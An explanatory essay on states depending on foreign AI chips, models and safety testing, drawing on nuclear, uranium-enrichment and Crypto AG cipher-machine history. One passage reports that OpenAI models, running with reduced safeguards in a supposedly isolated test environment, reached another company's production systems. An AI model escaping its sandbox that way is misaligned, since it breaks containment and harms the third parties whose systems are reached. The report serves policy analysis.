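# Trusting another country with AI compute, models and safety oversight

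## What a state hands over, and what it means to trust the partner

States increasingly run public services, businesses and cyber defences on artificial intelligence (AI) that another state has the legal power to withdraw or alter. They depend on other states for the chips that run AI models, the models themselves, and the tests that governments use to find out whether a model is dangerous. A state that holds such power is a supplier state, and a state that relies on what the supplier can withdraw is a dependent state. Supplier states are vulnerable too, because American companies operate AI data centres abroad, where the equipment is subject to the host state's police, courts and armed forces. Allied governments faced the question of when to accept such dependence before AI, over nuclear weapons, cipher machines and satellite navigation.

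### Chips, models and who controls them

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, on which developers train and run AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the number of weights at 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

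Most American developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, with customers' questions processed in a data centre. Other developers, now mainly Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A supplier can cut off internet access within hours, but a downloaded model keeps working, although its owner may never get a better version.

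Governments exercise power over this technology mainly through export controls, laws that require a company to get a licence before giving a technology to foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China from October 2022, extended them on paper to model weights in January 2025, and applied them to a running service in June 2026, after which the American developer Anthropic switched off two models for all users worldwide. Governments also test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, through bodies called AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do this work, sometimes jointly.

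AI compute is very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research organisation's collection of estimates, includes an October 2026 count based on customs records. By that count, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The older shares of 75% and 15%, which still circulate, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of individual large machines. Because the methods differ, the drop from 15% to 10% is not in itself evidence of a Chinese decline.

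The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Compute is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from the autumn of 2026, the co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated more roughly that the United States had upwards of thirty million H100-equivalents and China had around one million in Chinese-designed chips, with Chinese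 users reaching almost another million remotely in South-East Asian data centres. The estimates of China's holdings differ by a factor of about two, but all the 2026 figures put the American lead at about seven to one or more.

For models the gap is much narrower. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the United States and China as the only producers of frontier models in practice, and *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one as of March 2026. An overall score can hide larger differences on particular tasks. When the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 recent software vulnerabilities, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of twenty. Still, a third country can get models from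 either the United States or China, while it has hardly any alternative to American chips. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States itself depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

None of these shares translates directly into control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, and operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through operations on its territory. A government can put pressure on the directors of companies headquartered in its country and on company buildings within its borders, but neither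 connection alone amounts to control.

### Three ways to depend on another state

Delegation means leaving a function to a foreign partner while giving up direct control over how the partner performs it. In AI, states do this in three ways, each with different risks.

The most common arrangement is for a state to run its own services on a supplier's chips or models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that the supplier could then copy sensitive data that passes through its models, degrade the service or cut it off, keep the best capabilities for itself, and press the buyer to accept worse terms of trade. The supplier's values and design choices also pass into every application that others build on the model. Abecassis and colleagues are arguing for a joint project among middle powers, so they have reason to make the list long,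 but since June 2026 a cut-off, at least, has no longer been hypothetical. A supplier's government can also coerce a state without cutting it off. A government whose hospitals would lose a vital system overnight may concede a point in a trade negotiation simply because the other side controls a chokepoint, a position in a supply chain from which one state can cut others off.

If a supplier cuts a state off, chips in a domestic data centre keep running until they break or become outdated, but a rented model stops at once. A supplier can also fail without anyone intending harm. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the leading AI companies borrow far ahead of their earnings, and that a loss of market confidence could cause some services to close or change owners.

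Placing chips or weights in a host state exposes their owner instead. The host can seize the data centre or threaten to, thieves can take what is inside, and a fire or a war can destroy it. A stolen chip leaves a gap in an inventory and eventually wears out, but a thief can copy weights without removing anything, and no later agreement can get the copy back. War can also do harm without destroying a data centre. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail compute construction worldwide, but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

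Chips sold to one country sometimes end up in another, and this diversion can show up in trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion. Such records can also differ because officials classify goods differently, and the totals do not show who moved the chips.

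A Chinese company can also rent the chips and use them remotely. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The US government responded on 16 November 2026 with a new rule. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and places new requirements on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The licence requirement does not apply to American companies that operate data centres in the five countries, which suggests that the US government is more concerned about who operates a data centre than about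 which country it is in.

A state that relies on another's safety tests or incident warnings hands over a judgment rather than equipment. It lets a foreign institute decide whether a model is safe to use, or waits for a foreign government to report that one has misbehaved. The typical danger is false assurance. The testers may be wrong, may have tested something other than the product on sale, or may withhold a finding for their own reasons. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much results can depend on test conditions. The institutes switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure maximum capability, so the comparison does not describe those models as customers use them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also rested on a single benchmark. The institutes disclosed both facts, but a ministry that read only the ranking would miss them.

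### Trust, reliance and verification

A state trusts a partner, in the sense used here, when it accepts being vulnerable because it expects the partner not to exploit it or let it down. Reliance doesn't require that expectation. A country with only one possible source of advanced chips relies on that source whether or not it trusts it. Verification reduces how much a state has to take on trust. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre doesn't need to believe the host's inventory. But the count is only good for the day of the visit, and the state still has to judge how the host will behave next year. Scholars of international relations therefore look for signals that an untrustworthy partner would lose too much by sending.

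The expectation concerns both intentions and competence, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, namely disabling the safeguards and isolating the models inadequately. A foreign government can worry about such failures without suspecting OpenAI or the United States of ill will. A long alliance is good evidence that Washington means well by a partner, but almost no evidence that a laboratory's test environment is secure.

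Trusting another country also means trusting its companies, courts, agencies and future governments. AI companies have legal obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government, so a minister's assurance does not guarantee what a company will do, and the minister is not bound by the company's contract. A court can strike down the order on which an assurance rests, or compel a firm to disclose data that officials had promised to leave alone. Agencies within a government can also disagree. The Business Times quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that four agencies favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips, while the Commerce Department, which was in charge of the matter, did not. The next government may also change the policy. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden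 administration's January 2025 framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips, four months after it was issued.

### When delegation is worth the risk

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let G be the gain if the partner performs and L the loss if it fails, and count staying out as zero. If p is the probability that the partner performs, delegation is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

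p > L / (G + L).

With G = 20 and L = 80, the threshold is 80/100, or 0.8, so the state should delegate only if it thinks the partner is more than 80% likely to perform. The numbers here and below are illustrative. If the loss from failure is only 5 for another function, the threshold falls to 0.2, so the same partner can be good enough for one function and not for the other.

The p in the rule is the probability that everything that has to go right does. Suppose a state puts the chance that the supplier's present government keeps its word at 0.95, the chance that the company proves competent at 0.95, and the chance that the next government honours the arrangement at 0.9. If these are independent, p is about 0.81, which barely clears the threshold even though each probability is high.

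Zero is only a baseline for abstaining, which can still leave a state worse off. Abecassis and colleagues call the alternative to dependency "weakness", meaning that a state that limits its use of foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. If abstaining is valued at −10 instead of zero, delegation only has to do better than −10, and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

Many decisions concern how much to delegate. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, represent a country's openness by a number O between 0, self-sufficiency, and 1. The benefits are g ln(1 + kO), where g and k set their size, so each further step brings less than the one before. The costs of exposure rise in a straight line, at a rate we can call e. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity λ to risk, the best level of openness is

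O = (1 − α)g / (λe) − 1/k,

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. A country should open up further when the benefits are large and hold back as it becomes more sensitive to risk. Singh and Sengupta chose the straight line for simplicity and allow that the costs could rise more steeply. For a cut-off they probably do. Losing a supplier of 90% of one's compute is likely to be far more than nine times as bad as losing a supplier of 10%, because in the milder case the remaining machines can take over the urgent work.

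A state can also buy a fallback, a capability that it keeps at home or obtains from someone else for use if the partner fails. Suppose that G = 20 and L = 80, as before, and that a fallback costs 5 whether or not the state uses it and cuts the loss from 80 to 30. Delegation with the fallback then yields 15 if the partner performs and −35 if it fails. The average is 50p − 35, which is positive above p = 0.7. The fallback is worth buying when the expected loss it averts, 50(1 − p), exceeds its cost of 5, which is true below p = 0.9. So the state should not delegate below 0.7, should delegate with the fallback from 0.7 to 0.9, and should delegate without it above 0.9.

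| Probability that the partner performs | Value without fallback | Value with fallback | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −20 | −5 | Stay out |
| 0.75 | −5 | 2.5 | Delegate with fallback |
| 0.85 | 5 | 7.5 | Delegate with fallback |
| 0.95 | 15 | 12.5 | Delegate without fallback |

This calculation holds p fixed, and the fallback may change p. A supplier has less to gain from threatening a customer who can manage without it, which should make it more likely to perform. But it may also take the fallback as a sign of distrust, or lose interest in a customer who is preparing to leave, and either could lower p. At p = 0.85 the fallback adds 2.5, but that gain would disappear if acquiring the fallback lowered p to 0.80. If it raised p to 0.90, the arrangement would be worth 10, compared with 5 without the fallback.

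The source of the fallback matters too. Some states treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American leverage. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, and Singh reports worry at a leading Chinese laboratory that Washington might restrict or ban such models. A copy already on domestic servers would keep running in either case, but it would become outdated. A state that counts on newer versions therefore needs to estimate p for Beijing as well as for Washington.

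## Nuclear weapons and uranium: how allies came to depend on each other, 1943–1991

After 1943 several governments had to choose between building nuclear technology themselves and relying on a partner for it. Britain relied on the United States for weapons technology and later joined West Germany and the Netherlands in a company that enriches uranium. Iran paid for a share in a French enrichment plant. Argentina and Brazil, which had competed for decades, agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

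Uranium enrichment matters in most of these cases because it serves both power stations and bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. The same machines can produce either, so a state that shares them with a partner risks its security as well as its trade.

### Britain and the United States, 1943–1958

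British scientists did much of the early work on an atomic bomb, but wartime Britain could not spare the labour and materials for the huge plants a bomb required. At Quebec on 19 August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' efforts and avoid building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving others information about it. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain should get from the work after the war.

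The agreement promised full exchange between scientists doing the same research. It promised exchange on the design and operation of large plants only where a joint committee thought it necessary to finish the bomb quickly. Britain would need that engineering knowledge if it ever wanted to build its own plants.

The Quebec terms were written for the war. Roosevelt and Churchill extended them in a note at Hyde Park in September 1944, so that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. They kept the note so secret that when Roosevelt died the following April, the American officials responsible had no authenticated text, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy. In November 1945 Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed another short paper with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and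 Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

Within months the signatories disagreed about what those words meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department adviser Arneson, sets out both positions. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to the knowledge that would help it restart them. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less readily when Britain stood to gain. Truman replied that he had taken the phrase to cover basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant designs for plutonium plants. American officials also disliked the idea of building such plants in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. Attlee also sought Canadian help, urging King to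 take a strong position on the text, according to Acheson's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946).

Congress ended the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) prohibited any exchange with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government. Anyone who passed restricted data to a foreign nation to give it an advantage risked twenty years in prison, or execution if they also meant to injure the United States.

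Any later treaty approved by the Senate, or later agreement approved by Congress, would override the Act's restrictions. The wartime Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements met neither condition, so President Truman could no longer lawfully keep the promises Roosevelt had made in them. Most members of Congress did not know the arrangements existed. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947) records that in June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, remarked that there was a feeling in London that Washington had not observed the arrangements. The ambassador replied that the law bound his government.

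From July 1946 Britain and the United States divided new uranium ore equally. Britain's programme was small, so its ore piled up while the American plants ran short. Arneson recounts that the United States reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get that stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo. In the settlement of January 1948 it got most of the available ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws permitted. The settlement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right to veto the use of the bomb. Arneson concedes that the Americans went on to share less than the British wanted, and names the American 1946 Act as the obstacle.

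Meanwhile, a small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and British scientists tested it off Australia in October 1952. Talks with the United States about closer cooperation failed in between, partly because Klaus Fuchs was arrested in 1950. He had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission and had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, so Americans who opposed sharing could now point to a leak through their closest partner.

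Cooperation resumed after Britain tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it entered into force on 4 August, according to the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). Britain's ability to build the weapon itself had made the United States more willing to help, because sharing with a country that already had the weapon gave away less. The British tests were not the only cause, since the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 also made Washington keener to pool scientific effort with allies.

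Unlike the wartime promises, the new agreement was public and had a basis in American law. But it did not require the United States to give Britain everything it asked for. In the text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control specialists, each side shares information and materials if it judges that the cooperation benefits its own defence and security.

### Skybolt and the sale of Polaris

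Britain next became dependent on American missiles. In 1960 Harold Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile whose fixed launch sites looked vulnerable to a first strike. It chose to buy Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile that the United States was developing. President Eisenhower agreed to supply it if development succeeded, and Macmillan let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland.

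Skybolt was expensive and failed its early flight tests, and in late 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel it. The administration had judged the missile by American needs, with no intention of disarming an ally, and it had other missiles to fall back on. Macmillan had given up his alternative before anyone knew whether Skybolt would work, so the cancellation would leave Britain's bomber force without a modern missile.

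Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in December 1962 and argued that the United States owed Britain a replacement for the cancelled Skybolt missile. Some American officials would have been glad to see the British nuclear force lapse, but Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that already worked. Britain was to build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, although it could use the weapons on its own when supreme national interests were at stake. The governments signed a sales agreement in April 1963, and the first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. Margaret Thatcher's government later bought Polaris's successor, Trident, under an amended version of the agreement.

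Britain lost Skybolt but came out of the crisis with Polaris, a better weapon. The Skybolt arrangement did not entitle Britain to Polaris. Britain got it because the US president chose to help at a summit where the prime minister's political survival was in question.

### How independent the British force is

The present British force consists of submarines that carry Trident missiles with British warheads. The two countries divide the work as follows.

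| Part of the force | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | The prime minister alone decides | No formal role |
| Submarines | Designs and builds the boats and reactors | Contributes propulsion and other technology |
| Warheads | Builds and maintains them | Supplies some non-nuclear parts and shares design information |
| Missiles | Draws them from a shared stock | Makes them, and services them in Georgia |
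| Enriched uranium | Holds its own stocks | May supply more, in amounts that both governments agree |

British officials base their claim of independence on the first row. Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence's director of strategy for nuclear matters, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the prime minister has complete political control of the force (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). The ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* uses the narrower phrase "operationally independent" and adds that cooperation has greatly reduced British costs.

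Critics focus on the other rows. Lord Howell asked Pitt-Rashid whether other countries might conclude that Britain could not maintain a nuclear capability without American parts. Pitt-Rashid answered that doing without them would probably cost more and that some of the work would be more complex. He also agreed that more material flows to Britain than from it, and that Britain is the net beneficiary. When Lord Boateng asked what would happen if a president refused to keep subsidising Britain, Pitt-Rashid said only that this would be a matter for future negotiation.

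The public cannot easily measure the flow of nuclear material and components between the United States and Britain. Consortium News, a campaigning outlet, reports that British governments have long refused to say how much American nuclear material goes into British warheads. It also reports that researchers at the Nuclear Information Service, a group critical of British nuclear policy, counted nearly 1,000 non-nuclear components exchanged between the two countries from 2020 to 2023.

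The two camps are largely talking about different time spans. A British prime minister can defy Washington in a week-long crisis, but would struggle to do so for a decade. If the United States withdrew its support, a submarine already on patrol would still have its missiles, crew and orders. But the missiles would eventually need servicing, and Britain has no plant that does this. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a panel of former ministers, officials and officers, estimated that the force would probably last for months rather than years after a complete withdrawal.

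In July 2024 the two governments made the agreement permanent. Its articles on materials and equipment had previously needed renewal, most recently every ten years. Article 5 of the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout those articles. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) prints the old and new versions together. In both, the United States supplies uranium in quantities, at times and on terms that the two sides agree. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024.

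The change means cooperation can no longer lapse because a legislature is slow or distracted on a particular date. It gives much less protection against a president who decides to stop cooperating, since the two governments still have to agree on the quantities. Under the amended agreement, they settle disputes by consulting each other, so Britain has no tribunal where it could take a complaint. The Ministry of Defence's memorandum describes how the parties would protect shared information if the agreement ended, so they evidently still think it could end.

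The amendment also removed Parliament's regular occasion to review the arrangement. Pitt-Rashid first described several of the changes as housekeeping, but withdrew the word after Lord Boateng objected. Pressed on whether Britain could keep the review date, he conceded that this would be no great disadvantage, but did not expect the Americans to react well. UK Defence Journal's *Lords urge AUKUS expansion to Canada, Japan, South Korea* says the committee wanted the government to give Parliament a report in place of the renewals. In Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024), campaigner David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service accuses the government of trying to put the agreement permanently beyond democratic accountability. A parliamentary motion signed by 27 members also claims that permanent collaboration breaches the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government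 replies that the agreement does not transfer weapons and predates that treaty.

### Urenco: equal ownership and a theft

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took a different approach to uranium for power stations. Each was developing the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. They agreed to combine their efforts in a company called Urenco. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the negotiations ran from a declaration of principles in November 1968 to the treaty that ministers signed at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970.

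The agreement, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each state a right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company and can act only unanimously. It must consent before anyone exports the equipment, licenses the technology or passes information to another country. It also decides where the company may build major plants, and the company must follow its instructions. A single government can therefore block a deal that the other two want. In the late 1970s Dutch politicians used this power to hold up a contract to supply Brazil while they pressed for tighter safeguards on plutonium.

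The treaty also addressed the fear of being cut off by requiring the company to do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if it needed new plants. If money was short, a government could oblige the company to fill an order by providing the missing finance. In return, the three states gave up the right to exploit the centrifuge commercially by themselves. A government that wanted to start a new research programme for commercial use first had to offer it to the joint company, which had four months to accept. After ten years any partner could leave with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection would continue to apply until the governments agreed on replacements.

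Disputes that the governments cannot settle go to arbitration, unless one of them objects on security grounds. The treaty depends far less on the memory and goodwill of particular leaders than the papers Roosevelt signed for Churchill did. The partners also had their own plants, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and later Gronau in Germany, so none of them depended entirely on a plant in another country.

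None of these provisions stopped Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan repeatedly visited the Almelo plant with his employer's consent but without the required clearance. After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. That autumn he spent more than two weeks at Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned the firm.

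In 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work, and in December he left for Pakistan. He took knowledge of Dutch and German designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said three decades later that the Central Intelligence Agency had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow his activities. If that is right, the authorities knew about the danger and accepted it to gather intelligence. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

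Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for weapons, and it tested nuclear devices in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The unanimous-vote requirement covered only what the three governments chose to share, so it did not stop Khan from taking the designs. Some of the technology he took was German, so West Germany lost secrets through a Dutch firm that West German security officers did not supervise.

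The risk that a secret gets out grows with the number of organisations that hold it. If twenty firms and agencies each had an independent 98% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all twenty would keep it would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Urenco survived the theft, and the partnership grew. In 2005 the three governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France so that the French company Areva could use Urenco's process. The treaty's UK government text refers to the Almelo agreement and to a joint venture between Urenco and Areva for centrifuge research.

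### Eurodif: a shareholder without uranium

Under the Shah, Iran planned many nuclear power stations and tried to secure fuel for them through lending and investment. France was organising Eurodif, a company that would enrich uranium for several countries at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. A French court's findings in vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* describe a broad cooperation agreement of 1974 and two further agreements of February 1975. Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, with the French state guaranteeing repayment, and acquired an interest in Eurodif through a new company, Sofidif.

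The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a document that gives Iran 40% of Sofidif, and Sofidif 25% of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned only 10% of Eurodif. France owned 28% of Eurodif directly and the other 60% of Sofidif, which gave it 43% in all, and the plant was in France.

The law report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) records that Iran's new leaders repudiated the agreements after the 1979 revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first, and according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Eurodif never delivered any fuel. Iran demanded its loan back with interest. French companies demanded compensation for the contracts Iran had cancelled, and Eurodif and Sofidif had the repayments frozen while the courts considered their claims. Iran had made the billion-dollar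 loan to tie France to the project, but the loan also meant that French courts could block its repayment.

The quarrel soon involved matters unrelated to uranium. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* describes a draft agreement that French and Iranian officials initialled in 1986. French officials hoped a settlement would encourage Iran to help free hostages held by pro-Iranian militants in Lebanon. In July 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a final accord in Paris. According to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, the Iranian minister asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and the French minister did not sign.

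The governments settled at the end of that year. The Arms Control Association puts the repayment to Iran at $1.6 billion, including interest, and says French firms also received compensation. Iran kept its indirect shareholding, but according to a French text reposted by Akhbarboom, apparently an official note from the 2000s, the 1991 accords gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif attended meetings of Eurodif's supervisory board and collected dividends.

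Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran needs to enrich uranium itself. The history only partly supports them, because Iran cancelled first and for several years didn't want the fuel. By 1991 it apparently did, but its shares gave it no way to get any. An Almelo partner had a plant at home, a vote that could block decisions and a claim on the company's output, whereas Iran had a minority interest in a plant that another government could control by law and by force. Iran had also bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987. The designs had leaked from the Almelo partnership, and they helped Iran build its own programme.

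### Argentina and Brazil: inspecting a rival

Argentina and Brazil had no supplier relationship to protect, and each feared that the other was secretly working towards a bomb. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Both also developed enrichment plants outside international inspection, so neither could be sure what the other was doing, and each had reason to prepare for the other getting a bomb.

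Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved in October 1979, when the two countries and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Seven months later their military governments signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. During the Falklands war of 1982 Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London, which reassured the Argentine armed forces that Brazil would not take advantage of a defeat.

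Argentina's government told Brazil that it could enrich uranium before announcing it publicly in November 1983. Civilian presidents then took office in both countries, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. They met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, in November 1985 and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which outsiders had not been able to inspect. That September, Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's own success in enrichment before announcing it publicly, and the following April he invited him to the navy's centrifuge plant.

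The presidential visits showed officials on both sides that openness brought no immediate harm, and the technical staff got to know each other. The visits could not establish how much uranium a plant had produced. They were also difficult for each president, who had to persuade armed forces that were used to guarding these sites from the other country.

After exchanging visits, Brazil and Argentina agreed in November 1990 on a common system for recording nuclear material. On 18 July 1991 they signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that restricted their use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. It also closed a loophole by banning nuclear explosions for supposedly civilian ends. To check compliance, the agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

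Under ABACC, Argentina and Brazil each report how much nuclear material they hold, where it is and when it moves. Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, comparing the records with what they count and measure on site. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency. If one side commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement. A government that obstructs inspections can expect its neighbour to do the same, which would leave it unable to check the neighbour's programme.

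Two countries that inspect each other's nuclear facilities might agree to overlook violations. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. IAEA inspectors now check the same facilities alongside ABACC's but draw their own conclusions. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

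Inspection did not require Brazil or Argentina to give away its technology. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels to protect what it regarded as commercial secrets. The inspectors eventually agreed to measure the uranium entering and leaving without seeing the machines in full. Neither government has accepted the additional protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider rights to look for undeclared sites. The two countries' inspectors can verify declarations much better than they can rule out an undeclared plant.

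## Cipher machines, satellite signals and 5G networks: suppliers under suspicion, 1970–2020

A government that buys an encryption machine or a mobile network will find it harder to check than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because equipment with a deliberate weakness can work normally in everyday use. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from a Swiss company without knowing that American and West German intelligence owned it. European states relied on American navigation satellites whose civilian signal the US military deliberately degraded. British phone companies built networks with equipment from China's Huawei, while a special centre searched the equipment's software for flaws.

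### Crypto AG: the company the spies owned

During the Cold War, many governments bought machines from Crypto AG to encrypt the messages they exchanged with their embassies and armies. Its founder, the inventor Boris Hagelin, had moved his business from Sweden to Switzerland, whose neutrality reassured customers. He was cooperating with American intelligence before he sold the company. Brustolin (2020) dates the first negotiations to 1955 and an agreement with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to 1958. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each held half the shares from 12 June 1970. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994.

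A typical electronic cipher machine turned a secret setting, the key, into a long stream of seemingly random symbols and combined that stream with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. In a rigged machine, the stream had hidden regularities, so a codebreaker who knew the design could rule out most of the possible keys. Suppose a machine has 2⁸⁰ possible keys. A computer testing a billion per second would take about 38 million years to try them all. If a hidden flaw leaves only 2⁴⁰ keys to test, the same computer finishes in about 18 minutes. The buyer doesn't notice the flaw, because the scrambled text still looks random and the recipient can still read the message.

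The company also made machines with strong encryption, so not every customer was a victim. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) gives more than 120 buyer countries. *Operation Rubicon*, by the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives over sixty, perhaps because it covers a different period. According to the CIA's classified history, quoted by Daily Sabah (2020), the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. The two agencies also received the company's profits from selling the machines.

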